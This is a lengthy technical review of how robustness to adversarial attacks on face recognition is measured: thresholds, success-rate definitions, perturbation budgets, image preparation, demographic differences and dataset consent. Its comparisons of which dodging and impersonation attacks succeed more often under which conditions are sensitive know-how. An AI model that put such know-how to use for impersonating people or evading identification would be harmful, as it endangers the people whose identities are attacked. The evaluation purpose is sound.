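Yang and colleagues set each model's threshold where it makes the fewest errors on LFW. For their transfer experiments, Zhong and Deng chose the threshold that gives a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1% on LFW. These two methods can give very different FARs. A model with 99.5% accuracy makes about 30 errors on LFW's 6,000 pairs. If half of these are false accepts, its FAR is 15 out of 3,000 mismatched pairs, or 0.5%, five times the rate that Zhong and Deng allow.

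Suppose the squared distance between two pictures of Anna is 0.4, and between a picture of Anna and one of Ben is 2.0. The table shows how much an attacker has to change each distance.

| Attack | Distance before the attack | Change needed at a threshold of 1.4 | Change needed at a threshold of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna dodges | 0.4 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Ben impersonates Anna | 2.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

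Impersonation requires a smaller change than dodging at the lenient threshold but a larger one at the strict threshold. A claim that one attack is harder therefore means little without the threshold.

Zhong and Deng measured the threshold's effect on impersonation using Face++, which supplies thresholds for three FARs. Their most successful attack worked on 88.4% of pairs at a FAR of 0.1%, 81.7% at 0.01% and 73.7% at 0.001%. The success rate of their least successful attack fell from 80.5% to 51.9% over the same range. For dodging, *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* reports that a standard iterative attack with momentum, which keeps part of the direction of earlier steps, succeeded on 43.5% of CelebA-HQ photos at a FAR of 10%, 52.3% at 5% and 74.7% at 1%.

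Copying a threshold from an earlier paper is risky because the right value depends on how a program prepares the images. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* surveyed 13 methods for protecting photos and found that ten use the same four thresholds, which first appear in code from July 2021. These thresholds are meant to give a FAR of 1%, but they give 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned faces and 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. Thresholds that are too lenient make impersonation look more successful than it is. In the researchers' own run of AMT-GAN, correcting the thresholds lowered its success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% on the same altered pictures.

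### How many pairs does a false accept rate need?

LFW's standard test has 3,000 impostor pairs, so a FAR of 0.1% corresponds to three false accepts. The threshold lies between the third and fourth most similar impostor pairs, so replacing a few pairs could move it noticeably. The 95% confidence interval for the true FAR runs from about 0.02% to 0.3%. On Face++, a tenfold change in FAR, from 0.01% to 0.1%, moved the success rate by 7 to 14 points. If other models respond similarly, the small number of impostor pairs alone could shift a published success rate by around ten points.

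Setting a threshold at a lower false accept rate (FAR) requires far more impostor pairs. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) tests retrained ArcFace models on LFW and another dataset at FARs of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. At 0.001%, the standard 3,000 impostor pairs would produce an expected 0.03 false accepts, far too few to set a threshold. Comparing every LFW image with every other gives about 87 million impostor pairs, of which about 870 would be false accepts at that rate.

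These pairs are not independent, though, because each image appears in thousands of them. The calibration in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* has the same problem. Its 500 images form 124,750 pairs, and one unusual face can affect 499 of them, so the paper treats 500 as the sample size. The genuine accept rate (GAR) on MEDS-II has a similar problem because a few people supply many of the genuine pairs.

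A larger dataset helps most when it adds people. Yang and colleagues count 690,000 people in MegaFace, enough for 345,000 impostor pairs without using anybody twice. At a FAR of 0.1%, those pairs would give 345 false accepts and an interval of roughly 0.09% to 0.11%. Yang and colleagues used only 6,000 MegaFace pairs, which is enough to estimate how often attacks succeed but would be too few to set a strict threshold well.

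Testers also need to check a supplier's stated FAR on their own images. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* applied the Face++ threshold for a 0.1% FAR to 300 unaltered impostor pairs and measured a FAR of 1.7%. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.5% to 3.8%, but even its lower end is five times the stated rate.

### Which pairs count as successes?

Yang and colleagues count success over all pairs, including those the model gets wrong without an attack. Their adversarially trained model has 91.3% clean accuracy, so its "attack success rate" is 8.7% before anyone attacks it. That rate combines both kinds of pair. If all 522 errors were on genuine pairs, the rate for dodging would start at 17.4% and the rate for impersonation at zero.

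Zhong and Deng started their transfer experiments with 10,000 impostor pairs that had all been judged "different", so every success there comes from the attack. If e is the error rate before the attack and s is the success rate on pairs that were right, the two ways of counting are related by

success rate over all pairs = e + (1 − e) · s

as long as the attack doesn't correct any errors. Suppose an attack reverses 30% of the correct verdicts of two models. The all-pairs rate is 30.2% for a model with 99.7% clean accuracy and 36.1% for one with 91.3%, although both resist the attack equally well.

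The same choice affects the median change needed for an attack. A pair that the model already gets wrong needs no change, so it counts as zero under Yang and colleagues' definition. Leaving such pairs out would raise the median for their adversarially trained models and hardly change it for the undefended ones.

Operators can count all pairs to find out how often the system will be wrong under attack. Counting only the pairs that the system classified correctly before the attack isolates the attack's effect. Readers can convert between the two results if a paper reports the clean error rate separately for genuine and impostor pairs.

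Testers also have to decide how to score an image when the system finds no face in it. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* counts this as successful dodging, which makes sense for someone who wants to avoid being found in a search, but at a door lock that uses face recognition, the same failure keeps the attacker out.

The choice of reference picture also changes the score. Dodging tests often compare an altered photo with its own unaltered original, but a real system would usually hold other pictures of the person. In the CelebA-HQ tests at a FAR of 1%, the momentum attack succeeded on 74.7% of photos against their own originals. When an altered photo had to avoid matching any of the person's other photos, the rate was 92.1%. The rate was probably higher because the original is an unusually easy match, and because the threshold has to be stricter when a system may accept a match with any of several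 references.

### What does a budget of 4 mean?

For their black-box attacks in the L2 norm, Yang and colleagues set a budget of 4 on their averaged scale, which divides the norm by the square root of the number of pixel values. For a 112 × 112 colour image, with 37,632 values, the total change on the 0 to 1 scale is

4 · √37,632 / 255 ≈ 3.0

The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 allows a total change of 0.5, one sixth of what the face attack is allowed. But a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so on Yang and colleagues' scale, which measures average change, its budget is 0.5 · 255 / √3,072 ≈ 2.3. The face attack's budget on that scale is only 1.7 times as large. On a 160 × 160 face image, a budget of 4 on the same scale would allow a total change of about 4.3.

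Both scales are valid, but confusing them can lead to absurd conclusions. ArcFace's median for dodging under the adapted Carlini and Wagner attack is 0.79 on the averaged scale, which is a total of 0.60. The two values are close only because √37,632 happens to be fairly near 255. For a CIFAR-10 image, 0.79 on the averaged scale is a total of 0.17.

A "budget" can also be an average limit across the image. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* compares two versions of an attack on FFHQ, a collection of high-quality face photographs. Both have an average limit of 16 grey levels. One applies that limit to every pixel and succeeded on 60.1% of photos. The other allows up to 32 grey levels on the face and less elsewhere, and succeeded on 92.9%. If a paper reports only the average, readers can't see the reason for most of this difference.

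Small differences in budget matter most when an attack succeeds about half the time. In another run on FFHQ, the momentum attack worked on 3.2% of photos at a budget of 8 grey levels, 25.2% at 12, 59.6% at 16 and 96.3% at 32. Readers therefore can't infer much about the success rate at one budget from the rate at another, and a curve over several budgets is much more useful.

### Aligning, resizing and saving the picture

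Yang and colleagues align and crop each face before they attack the image. Someone who posts a photograph online cannot control these steps, because the recognition system aligns, scales and crops the face itself.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* measures how this affects an attack by scoring the same altered files twice, with a separate threshold for each kind of preparation, set at a FAR of 1%. The table shows the share of photos that avoid a match.

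| Attack and dataset | Whole photograph resized | Face aligned and cropped |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack, FFHQ | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Momentum attack, CelebA-HQ | 72.3% | 34.3% |
| Attack with a larger budget on the face, FFHQ | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| TIP-IM, computed on aligned faces, FFHQ | 17.8% | 42.9% |
| Momentum attack computed with both preparations, FFHQ | 68.2% | 74.6% |

An attack tends to work best when the images are prepared the way its designer assumed. The first three attacks were computed on whole photographs and are less effective on aligned faces, while TIP-IM is more effective on them. Accounting for alignment triples the momentum attack's success rate on aligned faces. A test that only resizes the photograph can therefore overstate or understate an attack's strength.

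Cropping explains little of the loss in attack success. On FFHQ, it lowered the momentum attack's success by 4.7 points, while resampling the picture at a different scale and position lowered it by 26.6. Resampling can alter or remove the pattern an attack adds. Suppose an attack raises one pixel by 16 grey levels, lowers the next by 16, and so on across the image. Keeping every second pixel leaves either a uniform increase or a uniform decrease, depending on the starting pixel. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes the change. Real attacks have less regular patterns, but moving the sampling positions by half a pixel of the resized image still lowered the momentum attack's success on one model from 66.0% to 10.5%.

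Saving the altered picture as a JPEG can have a similar effect. The momentum attack succeeded on 55.9% of photos at the highest quality setting, 35.5% at a quality of 50, and 28.7% at 30. The success rate of the attack with a larger budget on the face hardly changed, from 93.2% to 92.0%. None of the unaltered photos avoided a match at any of these settings, so compression alone doesn't explain the successes. A tester who saves pictures at low quality could conclude that a system resists the momentum attack fairly well, but an attacker could use the larger-budget attack instead.

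Rounding is a smaller problem, but it matters for the very small changes in RobFR. Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels. If an attacker's budget is 1.53, the median for dodging ArcFace, rounding a change of that size up to 2 would exceed the budget, and rounding it down to 1 would weaken the attack. With a budget of 8, rounding removes a much smaller share of the change. The safest procedure is to save the altered pictures and reload them before measuring the change and the success rate.

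The method used to resize the originals can also distort the measured budget. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* resized the CelebA-HQ originals with bilinear interpolation before attacking them. The largest change in the attacked pictures was 16 grey levels, as intended, when measured against those originals, but 53 when measured against originals resized with bicubic interpolation. The mismatch barely affected the similarity scores, but a reader checking the budget would have concluded that the attack exceeded it.

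### Known and unknown people

Training a face model moves pictures of the same person closer together and pictures of different people farther apart. If some of those people are also in the test set, their genuine pairs may start closer together and their impostor pairs farther apart than those of people who weren't in the training data. If a genuine pair starts at a distance of 0.2 instead of 0.4, a dodging attack has to add 1.2 instead of 1.0 to reach a threshold of 1.4. This overlap can make a model look more resistant to both dodging and impersonation.

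Some people in LFW and CelebA are likely to appear in the large training collections too, because all of these datasets contain many famous people. LFW's rules forbid this overlap, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhong and Deng report how many people their training collections share with LFW. Researchers can check for overlap with LFW by comparing names, but CelebA identifies people only by number, so they would have to match the faces. The most useful result would be separate scores for people who were in the training data and people who were not.

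Zhong and Deng's transfer experiments may have a more direct overlap between training and test pictures. They took the pictures to alter from MS-Celeb-1M and the target pictures from VGGFace2, and trained two of their four models on these collections. With the basic iterative attack, the changes produced with those two models transferred best, at 33% and 51% on average, compared with 8% and 20% for the other two. The training collections also differ in size and quality, so overlap is only one possible reason. With the strongest attack, changes from three of the four models transferred about equally well.

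Testing a face model on people it knows (closed-set) is a different task from testing it on new people (open-set). Tong, Chen and colleagues compared the two in *FACESEC*. For the closed-set test, they added a final layer to each of five public face models and trained it to name 100 people from VGGFace2, then attacked one new picture of each person. For the open-set test, they compared 100 frontal LFW photos with other pictures of the same people, at a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.1%.

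One attack was projected gradient descent with a limit of 8 grey levels. The other three made visible changes: printed glasses frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask with a coloured grid. The table shows how often dodging succeeded when the attacker knew neither the model's design nor its training data.

| Attack | VGG-Face, known people | VGG-Face, new people | FaceNet, known people | FaceNet, new people |
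|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Glasses frames | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. All three visible attacks succeeded more often against open-set systems, but projected gradient descent succeeded less often against them on both models. With 100 test photos, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is too small to explain most of these gaps.

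However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the people, because the photographs, the final layer and the attacker's training data also changed. Like Yang and colleagues, Tong and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, so genuine pairs that the strict threshold rejects before the attack raise the open-set rates. The sticker results show that FaceNet made very few errors on known people before the attack, but VGG-Face's error rate on new people could have been as high as 26%, the lowest success rate recorded against it.

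Tong and colleagues also show why "black-box" is too vague a description. In the closed-set test, stickers fooled FaceNet 92% of the time when the attacker knew the network design but not the training data, and 1% when the attacker knew the training data but not the design.

### What to state with a score

For readers to compare a robustness score with another, a paper has to state:

- the number of people, images and pairs, and which picture in each pair the attacker altered
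- the threshold, the images used to set it, and the false accept rate measured on clean pairs with the same image preparation
- clean error rates for genuine and impostor pairs, which pairs the success rate counts, and what happens when the system finds no face
- the budget with its norm, pixel scale and image size, and whether it is a maximum or an average
- how the system aligns, crops and resizes a face, and whether the score comes from saved files
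- the attack, its number of steps and what the attacker knows, or a standard test such as AutoAttack for classifiers
- the training data, and how many of the test people are in it.

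## Who is pictured in the face datasets, and may the images still be used?

Women and many ethnic groups are scarce in LFW, while almost half of the photographs in MEDS-II show Black people. None of the four face datasets is well suited to testing whether attacks succeed equally often on every group. Multi-PIE is the only one whose makers photographed volunteers.

### The people in the pictures

According to its home page, Labeled Faces in the Wild has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and many ethnic groups hardly appear or are missing. Afifi and Abdelhamed later added sex labels to the dataset. They started from automatic attribute values and first names, then checked every image by hand three times.

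The company that labelled CelebA marked about 42% of the pictures as male and 77% as young. "Young" has no stated age limit, and none of the 40 attributes records race. Multi-PIE has 235 men and 102 women, whose average age is about 28. Gross and colleagues describe 60% of them as European-American, 35% as Asian and 3% as African-American, so a tester would have only about ten African-American people.

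Founds and colleagues took race and gender for MEDS-II from police records, which rely on observation or on the person's own answer. They caution that race is ultimately a social or cultural interpretation. People aged 15 to 30 appear in 48% of the images and people over 50 in 9%. The researchers Keyes, Stevens and Wernimont say 47.5% of the photographs show Black people, who make up 12.6% of the US population, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*.

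All 12 false matches in Founds and colleagues' look-alike study were between African-American men, but they are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. They came from two groups totaling only five people, one a pair and the other a man who matched two others. Face recognition models also tend to confuse people of the same race. If each group had to be of a single race, and everyone in the dataset who wasn't Black were white, both groups would consist of Black people by chance about one time in five.

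### Why LFW is too small to compare groups

LFW's makers say they did not design it to support strong statistical conclusions about subgroups. A group that made up 5% of the people in the 6,000 test pairs would appear in about 150 of the 3,000 genuine pairs, so a dodging rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Impersonation would be even harder to measure because Huang and colleagues paired different people at random, so only seven or eight of the 3,000 impostor pairs (0.05² × 3,000) would show two members of that group.

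Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) has 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs for each of four groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. This shrinks the margin of error to about two points if the pairs are independent. Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) has more than 920,000 pairs, according to *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* (2022). Either would be a better starting point than LFW for comparing attacks across groups.

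### Do attacks succeed equally often on every group?

Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test to face verification in *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*. They chose 50 LFW people for each of six labels: Asian, Black, Indian, White, female and male. Within each label, they altered pictures to make each person impersonate each of the other 49, for 2,450 pairs. They also made 2,250 pairs across races for each racial group and 2,500 across sexes for each sex. They computed the changes on FaceNet and tested them on seven other models, including three commercial services.

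Embeddings of people from the same group tended to lie close together. Impersonation took a smaller change for faces from minority groups than for those from the majority. Altered faces tended to stay within their own group, and matching a face to someone in another group took a larger, more visible change.

Two people in a tight cluster, like look-alikes, start closer to the threshold than two people from different clusters. Clustering can therefore help an impostor but hinder someone who wants to hide among a wide range of other people. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that minority users need stronger changes to their photos for protection, especially against commercial services.

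The evidence is weaker than the large number of pairs suggests, because each set of 2,450 pairs involves only 50 people, and one unusual face can affect 98 pairs. Training on balanced data, or with a method meant to reduce bias, narrowed the differences between groups but did not remove them, and it lowered overall accuracy.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, studied a different task, predicting a person's age group. They used UTKFace, which has labels for age, gender and race, and Adience, which has labels for age and gender. For each group P and distance τ, they computed

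I(P, τ) = correctly classified images in P that are more than τ from a wrong answer / all images in P

They then compared the areas under these curves. Finding the exact distance to the nearest wrong answer is infeasible for a deep network, so they estimated it in two ways. Attacks give an upper bound. A certification method averages the network's answers over noisy copies of the image and gives a lower bound that holds with high probability for this averaged version of the network.

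On UTKFace, the networks tested were less robust on images of Black people than on other images, and more robust on images of Asian people. On Adience, robustness hardly differed between men and women. The two attack methods gave the same direction of difference in 708 of 755 comparisons across all the datasets and networks, so the choice of attack probably doesn't explain the result.

However, the measure mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. The networks classified only 66% to 71% of the UTKFace test images correctly, and every error lowers its group's measured robustness, even without an attack. If two groups had the same distances but clean accuracies of 80% and 60%, the area for the second would be a quarter smaller. Age may also matter, because images of children under 15 were more robust than those of people aged 40 to 60. A racial group with more children could look more robust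 for that reason alone.

More recent studies don't agree on which groups are easiest to attack:

- *Age checks.* *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) added makeup or facial hair to faces and counted how often a model's age decision changed. Beard stubble changed it for 24% of Indian people, the highest rate of any racial group, and lipstick for 11.4% of Black people, also the highest. East Asian people had some of the lowest rates. Eye makeup changed the decision for 4.8% of women and 2.4% of men.
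- *Celebrity impersonation.* In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), attacks that made a model mistake one white celebrity for another succeeded 62% of the time. The rate never exceeded 29% when either person was Black. The test had only ten celebrities, three of them Black, and the paper calls these results preliminary because pose and image composition also differed.
- *Backdoors.* *FIDA* (2026) tested a different kind of attack, in which the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training. Its success was not entirely uniform across the five racial groups in UTKFace. Some triggers, such as glasses or facial hair, also occur naturally, so some people could set one off by accident, but the paper does not measure how often this happens.

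*Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021), an earlier audit of commercial systems, found that adversarial inputs made existing biases against minority groups much worse. The tasks and attacks differ too much to combine these results into one ranking of groups. A developer would have to test the actual system, using the same attack and threshold for every group.

Defences can also protect some people better than others. In *Sy-FAR*, Najjar, Ronen and Sharif (2025) trained networks to recognise five male and five female celebrities, then attacked the networks with patterned eyeglasses. Even after adversarial training, some people were far easier to attack than others. The networks also mistook attackers for certain people more often than for others, which puts those people at greater risk of impersonation.

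Sy-FAR penalises a network when attacks from person i to person j succeed more often than attacks from j to i. If the two rates p match for every pair of people, the totals also match for any two separate groups A and B:

Σ p(i → j) = Σ p(j → i), summed over every i in A and j in B

The developer therefore doesn't have to choose the groups in advance. In tests that included siblings, the gap between the most and least robust person was at least 41% smaller than with the other methods. Equal rates in both directions still don't mean equal protection, because two siblings could each be mistaken for the other 50% of the time while an unrelated person is never mistaken for anyone.

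### Where the pictures came from

The makers of LFW and CelebA collected the pictures from the web, but appearing in a newspaper or being famous does not mean that a person agreed to be in a face recognition test. MEDS-II consists of arrest photographs that the FBI supplied after the people pictured had died.

Keyes, Stevens and Wernimont object that the US government, researchers and companies have tested face recognition on immigrants, abused children and dead people without consent. In their 2019 Slate article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Government Is Using Most Vulnerable People to Test Facial Recognition Software*, they call NIST perhaps the worst offender. They based their findings on public documents and freedom of information requests. They point out that MEDS-II includes mugshots taken before any trial, and that NIST lets companies and individuals download and keep some of its datasets.

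NIST replied that other agencies had collected the data for their own purposes, and that it used the data in line with rules for protecting human subjects. It added that the pictures for child exploitation investigations had stayed at the Department of Homeland Security. NIST also told Scientific American that such data go through human-subject, legal and privacy review before agencies share them.

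These answers address whether NIST followed the rules, but the objection is about consent. Keeping pictures of children at another agency also doesn't answer the complaint about MEDS-II, which NIST does distribute. Keyes, Stevens and Wernimont want stronger regulation more than they want more diverse datasets. Adding mugshots of Black people might make a test more informative, but it would increase the number of people whose photos are used without their consent.

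### Licences and withdrawn datasets

Access to the four datasets differs as much as their origins:

| Dataset | Source of the pictures | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | News photographs from the web | Direct download from the home page; the makers ask users to cite their reports |
| CelebA | Celebrity photographs from the web | Non-commercial research only |
| MEDS-II | Arrest photographs of people who have since died | On request from NIST, for anyone interested in biometric research |
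| Multi-PIE | Volunteers in a studio | By order from Carnegie Mellon University |

LFW's home page gives January 2018 as its last update. It lists a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, for its main downloads. If the official download links disappear, a researcher who finds LFW elsewhere can use the checksum to confirm that the copy is identical.

Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021) note in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* that European data protection law treats biometric data as personal data and requires informed consent. A European team may therefore need legal advice before using LFW or CelebA, even if the dataset's makers permit the use.

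Colbois and colleagues cite MS-Celeb-1M as an example of a dataset that is no longer available because of licensing or copyright problems. They also point out that collections of "celebrities" from the web can include ordinary people without their knowledge. The University of Washington has also stopped distributing MegaFace.

These withdrawals make published results harder to check, though they don't make them wrong. Zhong and Deng altered pictures from MS-Celeb-1M in their transfer experiments, and Yang and colleagues drew 6,000 pairs from MegaFace. Without an old or unofficial copy, nobody can repeat those tests on the same pictures. TALFW is easier to keep using because it consists of altered LFW pictures.

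Models trained on a withdrawn dataset also remain in use. Several of the 24 models in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (July 2026) were trained on MS1MV2 or MS1MV3, which are cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M. A robustness score on LFW can therefore depend on pictures that are no longer officially available.

### Can synthetic faces replace real ones?

Colbois and colleagues tried to replace Multi-PIE with generated faces. They used StyleGAN2, a generator trained on real photographs, and searched for the inputs that best reproduced Multi-PIE's pictures. From those inputs they worked out which direction to move an input, and how far, to change only the pose, lighting or expression. They then applied the same changes to new generated faces and called the result Syn-Multi-PIE.

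The table compares results for 64 real people and 64 generated ones. It shows the share of genuine pairs that four neural networks wrongly rejected at a false accept rate of 0.1%. Each cell gives the result for real people first.

| Model | Lighting changed | Expression changed | Pose changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, original | 11% / 12% | 30% / 25% | 55% / 51% |
| ArcFace, retrained on VGGFace2 | 8% / 10% | 16% / 44% | 40% / 47% |
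| Inception-ResNet v1 | 5% / 9% | 14% / 50% | 50% / 47% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 7% / 8% | 15% / 45% | 26% / 44% |

Colbois and colleagues conclude that error rates and rankings are often similar on real and synthetic faces. That is reasonable for lighting but not for expression, where three of the models made about three times as many errors on the synthetic faces. The original ArcFace ranked last on real faces with changed expressions but first on synthetic ones, so a developer who chose a model by testing it on the synthetic faces would have picked the wrong one.

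Newer generated faces do better. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* compared 12 synthetic datasets with seven real ones, including LFW. On four measures of verification errors, the average rank correlation with the real datasets was 0.87 for both MorphFace and Vec2Face, but only 0.03 for Syn-Multi-PIE. It was −0.52 for ControlFace10k, meaning that models that did better on the real datasets tended to do worse on ControlFace10k. Syn-Multi-PIE and ControlFace10k were designed for testing, while MorphFace and Vec2Face were designed for training, so a dataset's intended purpose is a poor guide to how well it works as a benchmark.

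Synthetic tests can also favour models trained on synthetic faces. On the SynFace project's synthetic version of LFW, a model trained on synthetic faces scored 99.98%, compared with 98.85% for one trained on real faces, according to *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition* (2023). *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* reports that on real benchmarks, training on SynFace's synthetic faces gave an average accuracy of 74.75%, compared with 94.79% for training on the real faces in CASIA-WebFace.

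All these comparisons use unaltered faces, so they don't show whether robustness scores would match. The closest evidence is from Kang and colleagues, who found that four models performed similarly on artificially aged faces and on real pictures taken at different ages, but ageing is not an attack computed against a model. For general images, *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that models trained on synthetic pictures were usually more vulnerable to adversarial examples than those trained on real ones. That is a reason to test face models trained on synthetic pictures separately, but it is little evidence of how well synthetic faces would work as test images.

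Researchers could measure this by running RobFR's attacks on pairs from LFW, MorphFace and Vec2Face, using the same models and keeping each model's threshold fixed on real faces. If the median change needed to fool each model was similar across the datasets, and the models ranked in the same order, synthetic faces could replace real ones for that attack. Defences and detectors would need their own comparison, since Wang and colleagues' detector, trained on LFW, failed even on CelebA-HQ, whose faces are real but computer-enhanced.
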